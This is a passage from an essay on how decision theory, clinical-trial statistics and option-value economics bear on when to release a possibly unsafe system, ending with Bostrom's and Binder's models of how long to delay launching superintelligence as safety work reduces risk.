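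The prostate figure is stricter than the customary 2.5%, but it applies to a large trial, because the model optimizes the trial's size as well as the cut-off. A conventional trial with an 85% chance of detecting the same effect would have 1,150 patients in each group. At that size, the model's formula gives a best rate for prostate cancer of about 5%, which is more lenient than the custom. The model therefore supports larger trials for common, milder diseases, but not a stricter cut-off for trials of the present size. For a trial of that size, 2.5% is best only if approving an ineffective drug is about four times as bad as rejecting an effective one.

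The 27.9% figure for pancreatic cancer counts the whole burden of the disease as the harm of rejecting an effective drug, as though the drug would have cured everyone. Few cancer drugs come close to that. If a drug removed a tenth of the burden, its c₂ would be 0.07, the same as c₁. For a type of pneumonia that is about as rare and has a severity of 0.07, the best rate is 4.5%. There is still a case for some leniency, but probably not for a rate as high as 27.9%.

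The model also assumes that all ineffective drugs have the same side effects and all effective drugs are equally strong. It leaves out money, which matters if patients or insurers pay for drugs that don't work. The decision is final in the model, although a regulator can withdraw a bad drug and a company can run another trial of a good one that was rejected.

Chaudhuri and colleagues, who include Lo and several FDA staff, instead used a patient survey to estimate the harm from wrong decisions. It asked heart failure patients which risks they would accept from an implanted device in return for longer life or easier movement. For a trial with 600 patients in each group, the best limit on the chance of approving an ineffective device was 3.2%, close to the customary 2.5%. For riskier devices or more cautious patients, it could be below 2.5%. Because the survey measured the value of particular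 benefits, this method doesn't treat every effective device as a cure.

### The FDA's 2026 draft guidance

In January 2026 the FDA issued draft advice to drug companies that would allow cut-offs like these. *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) covers trials that start from a *prior*, an estimate of a drug's effect from earlier information, and update it with the results. In one such trial, the maker of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections, combined the new data with data from an earlier study. The FDA approved the drug in 2022.

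The draft describes three ways to set the standard for success. A company can keep the customary 2.5%. It can calculate the probability that the drug works, say 98%, and ask whether the remaining 2% chance that it doesn't is small enough for the disease in question. Or it can choose the standard that minimises the expected loss from approving an ineffective drug or failing to approve an effective one. The company in the example sets its cut-off the third way, which is Montazerhodjat and Lo's method.

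The draft says little about how to use this option. Witold Więcek, a statistician, welcomed it in a blog post but pointed out that it gets only one generic paragraph, and he found it hard to imagine anyone confidently building a trial around that. Neither the draft nor a final version would bind the FDA or anyone else.

In March, Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek responded at greater length in the medical journal *JAMA* with *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*. They call it a major break that the agency no longer insists on the customary error rate when a trial uses substantial prior information, but they see the logic. The customary rate is the chance that a drug with no effect will succeed, which may be a poor guide if earlier studies suggest that the drug works.

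They worry that a company could choose an optimistic prior. In Montazerhodjat and Lo's model, raising the prior probability that a pancreatic cancer drug works from 50% to 60% raises the optimal rate of approving ineffective drugs from 27.9% to 51.2%. In the running example, staff who put the starting probability of an unsafe system at 2.5% instead of 5% could release it without a test. Gelman and colleagues propose that the company state its prior clearly and that reviewers be able to see how much the prior affects the result. They also want everyone to agree on the standard for success before the trial begins.

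### When applicants choose whether to take the test

A company's willingness to pay for a trial can reveal what it thinks of its drug. The economist Aleksey Tetenov used this idea in 2016 to set a limit on how lenient a test should be. Suppose a trial costs *C*, approval brings in revenue of *R*, and an ineffective drug passes with probability τ. A company that knows its drug is ineffective can expect to make τ × R − C by testing it. If τ is above C/R, testing it is profitable, and the regulator can expect many ineffective drugs. Companies have plenty of candidates they could submit, since they have abandoned an estimated 30,000 for every drug that reaches the last stage of trials.

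In *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2024), Bates, Jordan and colleagues extend the argument to companies that are unsure whether their drugs work. A company that wants to make money will pay for a trial only if it thinks the chance of approval is at least C/R. The chance that the drug is ineffective and passes anyway is at most τ, so the share of approved drugs that are ineffective is at most τ × R / C. They suggest setting τ at a quarter of C/R, which caps that share at 25%. The regulator doesn't have to know or trust the company's prior. It only has to assume that companies as a group are not losing money on their trials.

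They applied this to a simplified version of the FDA's rules in which the trials cost $50 million. If the agency requires two successful trials, an ineffective drug has a 0.0625% chance of passing both. For a drug that would earn $1 billion, at most 1.25% of approvals would be mistakes, so the agency could be more lenient. For one that would earn $10 billion, the limit is 12.5%. At $100 billion, even a drug that the company knew to be useless would be worth testing, so there is no longer a limit on the share of approvals that are mistakes.

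This is probably too pessimistic about very profitable drugs, because it assumes that a useless drug earns as much as a good one. Insurers may refuse to pay for a useless drug, and patients may sue. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) allows for lower earnings from ineffective drugs and for companies that dislike risk. In one of its cases, a $200 million trial has a 0.5% chance of passing an ineffective drug, and an effective one would earn $25 billion. The earlier method guarantees that at most 62.5% of approvals are mistaken. The newer method lowers that limit to 38.8%, or to 22.9% if companies are highly averse to risk.

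By this argument, Montazerhodjat and Lo's result has a weakness. Their model assumes that half of the drugs submitted are effective however lenient the test is, but a more lenient test would attract more ineffective drugs. If a useless pancreatic cancer drug had a 27.9% chance of passing and a trial cost $50 million, testing it would be profitable on average if approval brought in more than about $180 million. The share of approved drugs that work would be 78% if half of the drugs tested were effective, but only 28% if a tenth were. A regulator that wants a lenient test for drugs against deadly diseases therefore has to find another way to discourage companies from submitting ineffective ones.

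Tests that are easy to repeat have the same problem, because a developer can keep trying until one attempt passes. An unsafe system with a 20% chance of passing each attempt has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. Reviewers need to know how many attempts came before the successful one.

### Stopping a test early

So far the amount of testing has been fixed in advance. Wald, whose decision theory underlies the release threshold, also invented the *sequential test*, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. He developed it during the Second World War to inspect military supplies.

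After every observation, the tester calculates how likely the results so far would be if the system were unsafe, compared with if it were safe. Testing continues until this ratio reaches one of two bounds, which are determined by the error rates. To catch 80% of unsafe systems and flag 10% of safe ones, the company should stop and flag the system when the results are about 0.8/0.1 = 8 times as likely if it is unsafe. It should stop and pass the system when the results are about 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times as likely if it is safe.

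Suppose an unsafe system misbehaves in 3% of trial runs and a safe one in 1%. Each clean run then lowers the odds that the system is unsafe by about 2% (a factor of 0.97/0.99), and each incident triples them. A system with no incidents passes after 74 runs. One incident adds 54 clean runs to that requirement, and two incidents in the first seven runs are enough to flag the system.

Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. For the bell-curve scores used earlier, a sequential test needs about half as many observations as a fixed test if the system is safe and about 60% as many if it is unsafe. The sequential test therefore shortens the delay more for safe systems, which should be released.

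The tester has to set the bounds beforehand. Someone who runs an ordinary fixed test, checks it every day and stops at the first good result will clear far more unsafe systems than the stated error rate suggests. For the same reason, the FDA in its draft asks companies to specify the standard for success at every point where they might end a trial early.

### Why testing rarely rules out a catastrophe

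Sequential testing works well when failures are common enough to appear in the test, but rare failures are much harder to exclude. If a system fails with probability *q* in each trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is 5% when *q* is about 3/n. Statisticians therefore use the *rule of three*: after *n* trials with no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 trials with no failures, the failure rate could still be nearly 1%. Showing with the same confidence that a catastrophe happens less than once in a million uses takes about 3 million trials without one.

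Waymo's cars drove 50 million driverless miles without a fatal crash, and human drivers would have had about one over that distance. By this rule, that record shows only that Waymo's rate of fatal crashes was less than about three times the human rate.

Drug trials have the same limit. In Montazerhodjat and Lo's best trial for diabetes, 2,387 patients take the drug. Even if none of them suffered a certain fatal side effect, its true rate could be as high as 1 in 800. Montazerhodjat and Lo put the number of Americans with diabetes at about 24 million. If all of them took the drug, the side effect could kill 30,000 people.

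The company needs fewer trials than the rule of three suggests, because it starts from a 5% probability and requires only a factor of 1.75. Suppose a safe system never causes a catastrophe and an unsafe one causes it once in 10,000 uses. About 5,600 clean trials would then bring the probability below the threshold, whereas the rule of three would require 30,000. If an unsafe system instead caused a catastrophe once in a million uses, the company would need 560,000 trials. At 1,000 a day, these would take a year and a half, which is longer than the ten and a half months it should be willing to wait even for a certain answer.

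The trials also have to resemble real use, and for some catastrophes they can't, since a realistic trial could cause the disaster it was meant to rule out. Engineers often look for milder failures that might come first. If one minor failure in 100 turns into a catastrophe, then 30,000 trials without a minor failure would put the catastrophe rate below about one in a million, using a hundredth of the trials needed to show this by testing for catastrophes directly. But the result depends on the accuracy of the one-in-100 figure, and for a new kind of system there may be no past accidents from which to estimate it.

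## When irreversibility should decide the matter

When testing cannot rule out a catastrophe, the permanence of the possible harm is not enough on its own to justify holding the system, because every loss is permanent in some sense. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that time only runs forwards, so even an afternoon of work missed for a game of tennis is irreversible. Delaying a safe system by a month also causes a permanent loss, because nobody can use it during that month.

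Economists have a narrower argument, based on option value: new information is worth more to a company that can still act on it.

This argument goes back to two papers from 1974. In Sunstein's retelling, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) uses the example of a redwood forest that the authorities can preserve for recreation or open to loggers. If they can't yet tell what each choice is worth, they should be willing to pay something to wait until they can. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considers a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. It shows that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

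### The value of waiting to learn

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, derives the result with two periods. For the company, the first period is the next six months and the second is the remaining 114. Let d₁ be 1 if the company releases the system now and 0 if it waits. Let d₂ be 1 if it releases the system at the start of the second period and 0 otherwise. Let θ be the unknown fact, here whether the system is safe. B₁(d₁) is the benefit in the first period, and B₂(d₁ + d₂, θ) is the benefit in the second. If the company releases the system now, it can't take it back, so d₁ + d₂ stays at 1 whatever the company learns.

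Suppose the company will learn θ before the second period. Holding is then worth

V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}],

where E is the average over the possible values of θ, weighted by their probabilities. The company makes the better choice in each case. If it learns nothing, it has to make one choice for all cases, and holding is worth only

V\*(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

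Releasing now is worth B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)] with or without the information, because the company can no longer act on it. Option value is the difference that learning makes to the value of holding:

V̂(0) − V\*(0) = E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

Environmental economists call this quasi-option value. It is never negative, because the company can always ignore what it learns. More formally, for every value of θ, the better choice yields at least as much as either choice made without knowing θ, so its average yield is at least as high. The proof does not assume risk aversion. Fisher remarks that using averages as though no information were coming may seem irrational, but that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including him, have done it.

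The table applies this to the company.

| Choice | Result if safe (95%) | Result if unsafe (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 120 | −200 | 104 |
| Hold for six months, learn nothing, then release | 114 | −200 | 98.3 |
| Hold for six months, then release only if safe | 114 | 0 | 108.3 |
| Release now and withdraw the system if it proves unsafe | 120 | −20 | 113 |

The option value is 108.3 − 98.3 = 10 units, which is the value of a 5% chance of avoiding a 200-unit loss. The expected cost of delay is 5.7 units, so holding is better by 4.3 units.

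In the last row, the review continues while people use the system, and the company withdraws an unsafe system before it does more than 20 units of harm. Releasing now is then 4.7 units better than holding, although the system is as likely to be unsafe as before. The company can act on the review's findings either way, so it gains little by waiting for them.

Most releases fall between these cases. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, describes reversibility as a matter of degree and adds that some effects are easier to reverse than people expect. Suppose the company has some chance of withdrawing an unsafe system in time, and otherwise loses the full 200. Releasing now would be better if that chance were above 48%. A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers might reach that figure if it could detect the harm early enough, but one that publishes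 the model's weights almost certainly could not.

### The option to postpone an investment

Business investment raises the same problem. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* describes most investments as largely irreversible, because a firm cannot get its money back, but possible to delay. In a 1994 book, the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compared the opportunity to make such an investment to a call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Investing uses up the option, so the firm should count the option's value as part of the cost.

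One of Dixit and Pindyck's examples is a factory that costs 1,600 to build and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for 200 today. Next year the price will rise to 300 or fall to 100, with equal chances, and stay there forever. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework (2015)* works through the example at an interest rate of 10%. Building now is worth 600, so a firm that had to decide now or never would build. But waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth 773. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the difference, 173.

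Fisher argued that this was the same quantity as the option value in environmental economics, since both compare the average payoff from making the best choice in each outcome with the average payoff from the single choice that is best overall. In *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, Mensink and Requate showed that his proof contained an error, and Fisher conceded the point in 2005. The two approaches lead to the same decision, but they count the losses from waiting in different parts of the calculation.

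Environmental economists measure only the value that the information adds. For the factory this is 227, because waiting a year and then building regardless of the price would be worth about 545. Dixit and Pindyck's figure also subtracts the 55 that the firm loses by starting a year late. For the company in the example, the environmental economists' figure is 10 and Dixit and Pindyck's is 4.3. *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?* (Aslaksen and Synnestvedt, 2004) shows that the two can coincide if the decision-maker would not have gone ahead without the information. If the system were 50% likely to be unsafe, the company would refuse to release it on present evidence, and both option values would be 57.

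As Traeger (2013) explains in *What's the Option?*, the two values need different decision rules. The company should hold if Dixit and Pindyck's value is positive, but a quasi-option value justifies holding only if it exceeds the expected delay cost. If the review took twelve months instead of six, the information would still be worth 10 units, but the expected delay cost would be 11.4, so the company should release. The company also shouldn't dismiss the 10 units as too small to matter next to the 104 from releasing now. Holding for six months gives up only 5.7 units, since the company will probably still release the system later.

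The few measurements of option value in real decisions differ on how much it matters. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of forests in Costa Rica. Uncertainty about what the forests were worth justified preserving more of them, but it made much less difference than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count benefits to other countries. In a survey of only 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, respondents valued the chance to learn more for a year at over 75% of what they would pay, on average, for the improvement.

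### What has to be true for holding to win

Fisher lists three conditions for giving the reversible choice extra weight: the costs and benefits are uncertain, there is a prospect of reducing that uncertainty over time, and at least one choice cannot be undone. Under these conditions, keeping the choice open has some value, but the harm from delay may still outweigh it. For irreversibility to decide the matter, several other conditions must also hold.

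Irreversibility should decide the matter only if the permanent loss is large compared with the cost of delay. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, as Sunstein says, but it doesn't justify special precautions. In the example, the loss has to exceed 114 units. A larger loss makes the information from a hold more valuable, until the loss reaches 2,166 units. Above that, a company that expected to learn nothing from a hold would never release the system afterwards, so the option value stays at 108.3 units, the full value of an informed hold.

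Waiting also has to produce information or a repair. According to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing if the uncertainty cannot be resolved. If the company would release the system anyway after a six-month review that gave no answer, holding is better only if the chance of an answer is above 57%. If the company could use the six months to repair a faulty system instead of scrapping it, holding would be worth up to 114 units, even if nobody found out whether the repair had been necessary.

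A review has option value only if its result could change the decision. Suppose the review will move the probability that the system is unsafe from 5% to either 2% or 8%, with equal chances, and that no further review is possible. By then 114 months will remain, and the company should release any system that is less than 36.3% likely to be unsafe. It would release the system in either case, so the option value is zero.

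A review may change the company's decision and still not be worth the delay. Suppose there is a one-in-eight chance that the review raises the probability to 40%, and that otherwise it shows the system to be safe. The company would scrap the system after the bad result. But releasing it at 40% would lose only 11.6 units on average, so a one-in-eight chance of avoiding that loss is worth about 1.5 units, much less than the 5.7 units lost to the delay. A review is worth most when it can reveal that releasing the system would be a serious mistake. If the company has promised investors a release date and will keep it whatever the reviewers find, the review has no value to the company.

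Irreversibility should decide the matter only if the delay does not cause an equally serious permanent loss. Suppose the system is a treatment for an outbreak that is about to peak, so that 60 of the 120 units of benefit come in the first six months. The expected cost of delay is then 57 units instead of 5.7. The possible harm is just as permanent and the information is still worth 10 units, but the company should release at once. It could still release after the hold, but half of the benefit would be gone.

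Finally, the company must still be able to release the system later. A new law might ban it, the company might run out of money, or a rival might release a similar system first. If such an event would leave the company with nothing, a 4% chance of it would be enough to cancel the advantage of waiting.

A 20% chance of getting no answer and a 2% chance of losing the option together reduce the hold's value to 104.2 units, practically the same as releasing now. Irreversibility should not decide a case this close, because a small change in any estimate would change which choice is better. If an unsafe release would lose 1,000 units instead of 200, the same imperfect hold is worth 96.3 units and releasing now only 64. The company can then hold without first determining exactly how good the review is.

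### When better information justifies less caution

So far the company has had only two choices in each period, to release the system or hold it. If better information will arrive whichever it chooses, the prospect of that information raises the value of holding or leaves it unchanged, and does not change the value of an irreversible release. But when a decision-maker can choose *how much* to do, the prospect of better information can justify doing more now.

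Larry Epstein published the general test in 1980. It is based on how much one more unit of the activity today raises or lowers later welfare, and how that amount varies with the decision-maker's beliefs. If the amount is a concave function of beliefs, meaning that its average over spread-out beliefs is lower than its value at the average belief, the prospect of better information is a reason for less activity today. If the function is convex, that prospect is a reason for more. The test is hard to apply because it isn't obvious which shape the function has in a real problem.

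Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, worked out the answer for a substance that may prove toxic. A society consumes an amount c₁ now and c₂ later. A fraction δ of what it consumes now remains toxic, so the later stock is δc₁ + c₂, and each unit of the stock does damage *x*. Nobody knows *x* at first, but evidence about it arrives before the society chooses c₂. The society chooses c₁ to maximise

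u(c₁) + E[max E{v(c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂))}].

Here *u* and *v* measure the welfare from consumption in each period. The outer average is over the evidence that might arrive, the maximum is over c₂, and the inner average is over the damage that remains uncertain.

Better evidence has two opposite effects on consumption today, *c*₁. It lets the society make better choices later, so people expect to be better off and have less reason to save today. But the society will also consume more after good news and less after bad news, which makes its future consumption more variable and gives it a reason to save more now. Which effect is larger depends on two properties of *v*. Absolute risk aversion, *A* = −*v*″/*v*′, measures dislike of risk. Absolute prudence, *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″, measures how strongly a riskier future makes people save. Better evidence reduces consumption today if and only if *P* is greater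 than 2*A*.

For the most common form of *v*, in which a person's attitude to gambling a given percentage of their consumption doesn't depend on how rich they are, A = γ/c and P = (γ + 1)/c, where γ is relative risk aversion. The condition P > 2A then becomes γ < 1. A person with γ below 1 would accept an even chance of doubling or halving their consumption. Many people would refuse that gamble, and for them the prospect of better evidence is a reason to consume *more* of the suspect substance now. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ ranging from 0.1 to 100, so the evidence doesn't settle whether γ is normally below 1.

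They illustrate this with a numerical example in which evidence can shift the probability of high damage from 50% to 70% or 30%. When γ is 0.5, expecting this evidence reduces consumption today from 10 to 4. Consumption falls below 2 if there is also a limit on cleanup, meaning the society can't remove the toxic stock faster than it decays. When γ is 1, expecting the evidence changes consumption only if the limit applies. When γ is 2, expecting the evidence raises consumption if there is no limit. With the limit, the effect can switch between raising and lowering consumption as the evidence improves.

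The exact condition holds for a standard family of welfare functions, for small risks, and for risks with only two possible levels of damage. Outside these cases, Gollier and colleagues found no general rule based on attitudes to risk alone.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) replied in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that such conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so irreversibility can still justify caution when they are not met. The two sides are partly answering different questions. Gollier and colleagues want a rule that holds for every possible improvement in the evidence, while a decision-maker usually faces one particular improvement, for which a weaker condition may be enough.

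Narain and colleagues also re-examined one of Epstein's supposed counterexamples, in which a firm must buy machines before it knows the price of its product but can hire workers afterwards. When the firm expects better information, it sometimes buys more machines and sometimes fewer. They argue that both responses preserve flexibility. If workers can easily replace machines, a firm with few machines can still produce a wide range of output. If they can't, the firm needs more machines to keep that range, so the cautious choice is sometimes to buy more.

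Narain and colleagues accept another counterexample, in which people decide how much to save before learning what return later savings will earn. Saving more keeps more choices open, but people who strongly want steady consumption may save less when they expect to learn the return. They call this a somewhat special case, but with standard welfare functions it arises whenever γ is above 1, which is not unusual if the estimates run up to 100. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* gives a more direct test, under which irreversibility favours caution if information is worth more to a decider who has kept more flexibility.

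The original 1974 result is enough for a decision simply to release or hold. The later work matters when a company is choosing how many people may use a system whose harm accumulates with use. The company can't assume that the prospect of better evidence next year is a reason to admit fewer people this year.

### Precautions that nobody can undo

Precautions can be irreversible too. According to Gollier and colleagues, the economist Charles Kolstad observed in 1996 that a society may invest in pollution control, learn that the pollution does little damage, and be unable to get rid of the equipment quickly. In his model, this kind of irreversibility makes early precaution a mistake, and the society does better to find out first whether it needs the equipment.

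Suppose the company can spend 8 units on a safeguard that would certainly make the system safe. If it buys the safeguard now, it can release at once and get 112 units. If it waits six months and buys the safeguard only if the review shows it is needed, it gets 113.6 on average. Waiting is better because buying now has a 95% chance of wasting the 8 units. If the company could return an unnecessary safeguard for a full refund, buying it now would be worth 119.6 and would be the better choice. Without a refund, it should buy at once only if the safeguard costs less than about 6.3 units.

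The company can sometimes delay the safeguard without delaying the release. If it could limit the harm to 20 units while the review continued, its best plan would be to release now without the safeguard and add it only if the system proved unsafe, which is worth 118.3 units. With the original loss of 200, the same plan would be worth 109.3, less than either buying the safeguard now or holding. Avoiding the cost of an unnecessary safeguard can therefore justify releasing first, but only when the harm in the meantime is fairly small.

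### Permanent losses on both sides

Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, used the idea of option value to develop a narrower precautionary principle for regulators. Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who face an irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood should spend resources to keep the ability to prevent it later. The principle doesn't set the amount, which depends on the details of the case.

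In his 2008 essay, Sunstein separates two meanings of irreversibility. In the economic meaning, an irreversible choice gives up flexibility that might be valuable later. The other meaning concerns the loss of something unique, such as a species. People who mourn a species don't think of it as equivalent to any sum of money. Sunstein calls such losses incommensurable, meaning that we can't properly measure them on the same scale as other goods, but he doesn't mean that they are infinitely bad. The economic meaning supports spending more on precautions, whereas the second is a reason to recognise what kind of thing would be lost and doesn't favour any particular policy.

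Counting the company's loss as 200 units assumes that losses can be measured on a common scale. If an unsafe release could destroy something irreplaceable, the company might reasonably refuse to express that loss in units. It would still have to decide how much risk of the loss to accept, and delay might also put something irreplaceable at risk.

Permanence can also make a harm more serious. Two hundred deaths are worse than two hundred illnesses from which people recover. But the company should already have included this difference when it estimated the loss at 200, and it accounted for the option value when it compared an informed hold with an immediate release. Demanding an extra margin of safety because the harm is irreversible would therefore count irreversibility twice.

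In climate policy, both acting and waiting can cause permanent losses. The judge Richard Posner has argued that modest emissions cuts now would give us the option to slow global warming more cheaply later, since greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for so long. Sunstein thinks the argument is correct but incomplete. Money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered either, and a move away from fossil fuels may increase the use of nuclear power, which has its own irreversible risks. Fisher has written that it isn't clear in the abstract whether irreversibility calls for investing in emission controls sooner or later. Sunstein still favours greater investment because he judges the losses from climate change to be larger; their irreversibility alone would not have been enough.

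The same comparison applies when people die during a delay. If the units in the example are lives, holding leads to 5.7 deaths on average and prevents 10. All of these deaths are permanent, so permanence does not favour either choice, and the company should hold because doing so prevents more deaths than it causes. The company can still end a hold later, whereas it cannot take back a release.

The people who are waiting may not have that ability. For a patient who will die within six months without a drug, a six-month hold is the same as a permanent refusal. If the drug's possible benefit and harm to the patient were in the same ratio as the company's 120 and 200 units, taking it now would be the better choice as long as the chance of it being unsafe was below 37.5%. The company's threshold for a six-month hold is 2.9%.

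## How long to wait when safety is improving

A company can delay a release to make its system safer as well as to find out whether it is safe. Unlike a review, which ends when the company has its answer, safety work has no natural end, because another month could always make the system a little safer. The company therefore needs a rule for when to stop.

Suppose no review is available, but safety work lowers the 5% probability that the system is unsafe by a constant proportion each month. Waiting still loses 1 unit a month if the system is safe. If the probability falls at less than about 6% a month, the company should release at once. At 10% a month, it should wait almost five months and release when the probability is 3.1%. At 50% a month, it should wait about four months and release at 0.6%. The company should not wait more than six months at any rate of improvement.

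### The stopping rule

The company loses a fixed amount for each month of delay. When a system would save lives, each year of delay instead means the deaths of some people it would have saved. Bostrom cites a minimal model of this choice that Binder published in 2021. It compares the one-off risk of releasing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with the background danger that builds up before release.

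Let *p* be the probability that releasing the system now would end in catastrophe. Safety work lowers it at a proportional rate *g*, so from a starting value of p₀ it falls to p₀e^(−gt) after *t* years. Waiting carries a hazard rate of *m*, the chance per year that the people who are waiting die or lose the benefit for good in some other way. They get the benefit only if they survive until the release and the release goes well, which has a probability of

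e^(−mt) × (1 − p₀e^(−gt)).

Waiting a little longer lowers this probability in proportion to m × (1 − p) and raises it in proportion to g × p. The decider should wait while the gain is larger than the loss, and release when they are equal, which happens at

p = m / (m + g).

This is the release threshold D / (D + L) applied to one more moment of waiting. If the system is safe, waiting loses *m*. If it is unsafe, the developers have a chance *g* of fixing it during the wait.

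Suppose the initial risk is 50% and the people waiting have 40 years left to live on average, so that *m* is 2.5% a year. If *g* is 20% a year, release should wait until the risk falls to 11%, which takes 7.5 years. If *g* is 200%, which cuts the risk by 86% in the first year, release should wait until the risk falls to 1.2%, which takes about 1.9 years. If *g* is only 2%, the initial risk is already below the threshold of 56%, so release should be immediate.

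Moderate progress justifies the longest wait, because when progress is slow a year of waiting leads to more deaths than it prevents, and when it is fast the safety work is soon finished. With these numbers, the longest wait is a little over nine years, when *g* is about 8%.

Speeding up the safety work is better than waiting longer for it. Releasing at once gives a 50% chance of a good outcome. Waiting 7.5 years with *g* at 20% raises that chance to 74%. Doubling *g* to 40% raises the chance to 82% and shortens the wait to 5.4 years.

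Recalculating the best delay later would keep giving the same answer and postpone the release forever, as one reader of Bostrom's paper worried, only if the risk stayed the same. In the example with *g* at 20%, the risk after three years is 27% and the remaining wait is 4.5 years. But people may still keep postponing. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who balks at cold water each time he is about to get in, and adds that a new group of healthy decision-makers might have its own reasons for delay.

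The rule also gives no value to the years before the release, which matter a great deal if the wait would be long and tolerable. As a result, when *g* is close to zero, the threshold is close to 100%, and people following the rule would accept almost any risk.

### Whose losses count

The right value of *m* depends on whose losses count. A *person-affecting view* counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist anyway. An *impersonal view* also counts the welfare of possible future people, whether or not they ever exist.

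If only people alive today count, everyone who dies before the release never gets the benefit, and *m* is about 2.5%. On an impersonal view, later generations can still enjoy the benefit, so the main danger in waiting is that something else destroys humanity first. Suppose the chance of that is 0.1% a year. With the same 50% initial risk and *g* at 20%, the best wait rises from 7.5 years to 23, and the risk at release falls from 11% to 0.5%.

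The table gives the best wait for four values of *m* when the initial risk is 50%. The figures are based on a constant yearly chance of dying for each person, although the real chance rises with age.

| Yearly loss from waiting (m) | g = 2% | g = 20% | g = 200% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%: humanity's risk from other causes | 118 years | 23 years | 3.5 years |
| 1%: a fairly young person's risk of death | 20 years | 12 years | 2.3 years |
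| 2.5%: the average for people alive now | Release at once | 7.5 years | 1.9 years |
| 10%: a very old or sick person's risk of death | Release at once | 2 years | 1.2 years |

When progress is fast, everyone in the table would release within four years. When it is slow, they disagree by more than a century.

### Bostrom's case for accepting a high risk

Bostrom's 2026 paper works out the person-affecting side of this comparison in detail. It starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have about 40 more years on average. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which would mean living about 1,400 years. If a failed launch kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy as long as

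(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

or *p* is below 97%. The release threshold gives the same answer, since success adds 1,360 years and failure costs 40.

The 97% limit depends heavily on the assumption that everyone would get the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 to 60 years, the limit would fall to 33%, or to 67% if life afterwards were also twice as good. The 97% also comes from comparing launching with never launching, the comparison most favourable to release. Bostrom has since written that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable on this basis, because the calculation covers only the effect on life expectancy.

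Bostrom then lets the risk fall over time, as in the stopping rule, and adds other considerations one by one. The table shows the best waiting times when the initial risk is 50%. Each column keeps the assumptions of the one before it.

| Yearly fall in risk | Counting years of life only | Discounting the future at 3% a year | Life twice as good after launch | Extra years worth less in a long life |
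|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Never launch | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | 29 years | Launch at once | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait in the third column because most of the gain from a launch lies centuries away, while the years that a failure would destroy are close. But it can shorten the wait if life after the launch would be vastly better, because an impatient person wants that life sooner. Let *d* be the discount rate and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch. If life becomes longer but no better, the best risk at launch is (m − m₁) / (m + d + g), which falls as *d* rises. If life becomes enormously better, the best risk is close to (m + d) / (m + d + g),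 which rises with *d*. With *m* at 2.5% and *g* at 20%, raising *d* from 0 to 3% lowers the best risk at launch from 10.8% to 9.5% in the first case and raises it from 11.1% to 21.6% in the second.

The second formula also limits the risk that a better future can justify. Without discounting, this limit is the stopping rule, m / (m + g). Even an infinitely good outcome doesn't justify launching at a higher risk, because a safer launch later would bring the same outcome.

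### How much a longer life is worth

The last column allows for the possibility that an extra decade matters less to someone who already expects 1,390 years than to someone who expects 30. Bostrom points out that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He measures this reluctance with relative risk aversion, the γ of the previous section, applied to years of life instead of consumption. He takes 0.26 as a typical value, based on studies in health economics.

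Bostrom's value of γ makes the decider only slightly more cautious. A person with that γ who doesn't discount future years would still accept a risk of up to 93% if the choice were between launching now and never launching. They would also accept a 40% chance of immediate death in exchange for doubling their remaining life. Anyone who would refuse that gamble needs a higher γ and should wait longer than Bostrom's table suggests.

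In the model with all these considerations, launching at the best time can still be very dangerous. If the risk starts at 50%, it is 20.6% at launch when it falls by 10% a year and 4.2% when it falls by 50% a year. The risk worth accepting therefore depends more on how quickly safety work succeeds than on people's general tolerance for risk.

### A pause once the system exists

Safety is unlikely to improve at a constant rate. Before a system exists, researchers have to study weaker ones and guess what the final one will be like. Once they have it, they can probe it directly and use it to help with their research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by a slowdown as the easiest improvements run out.

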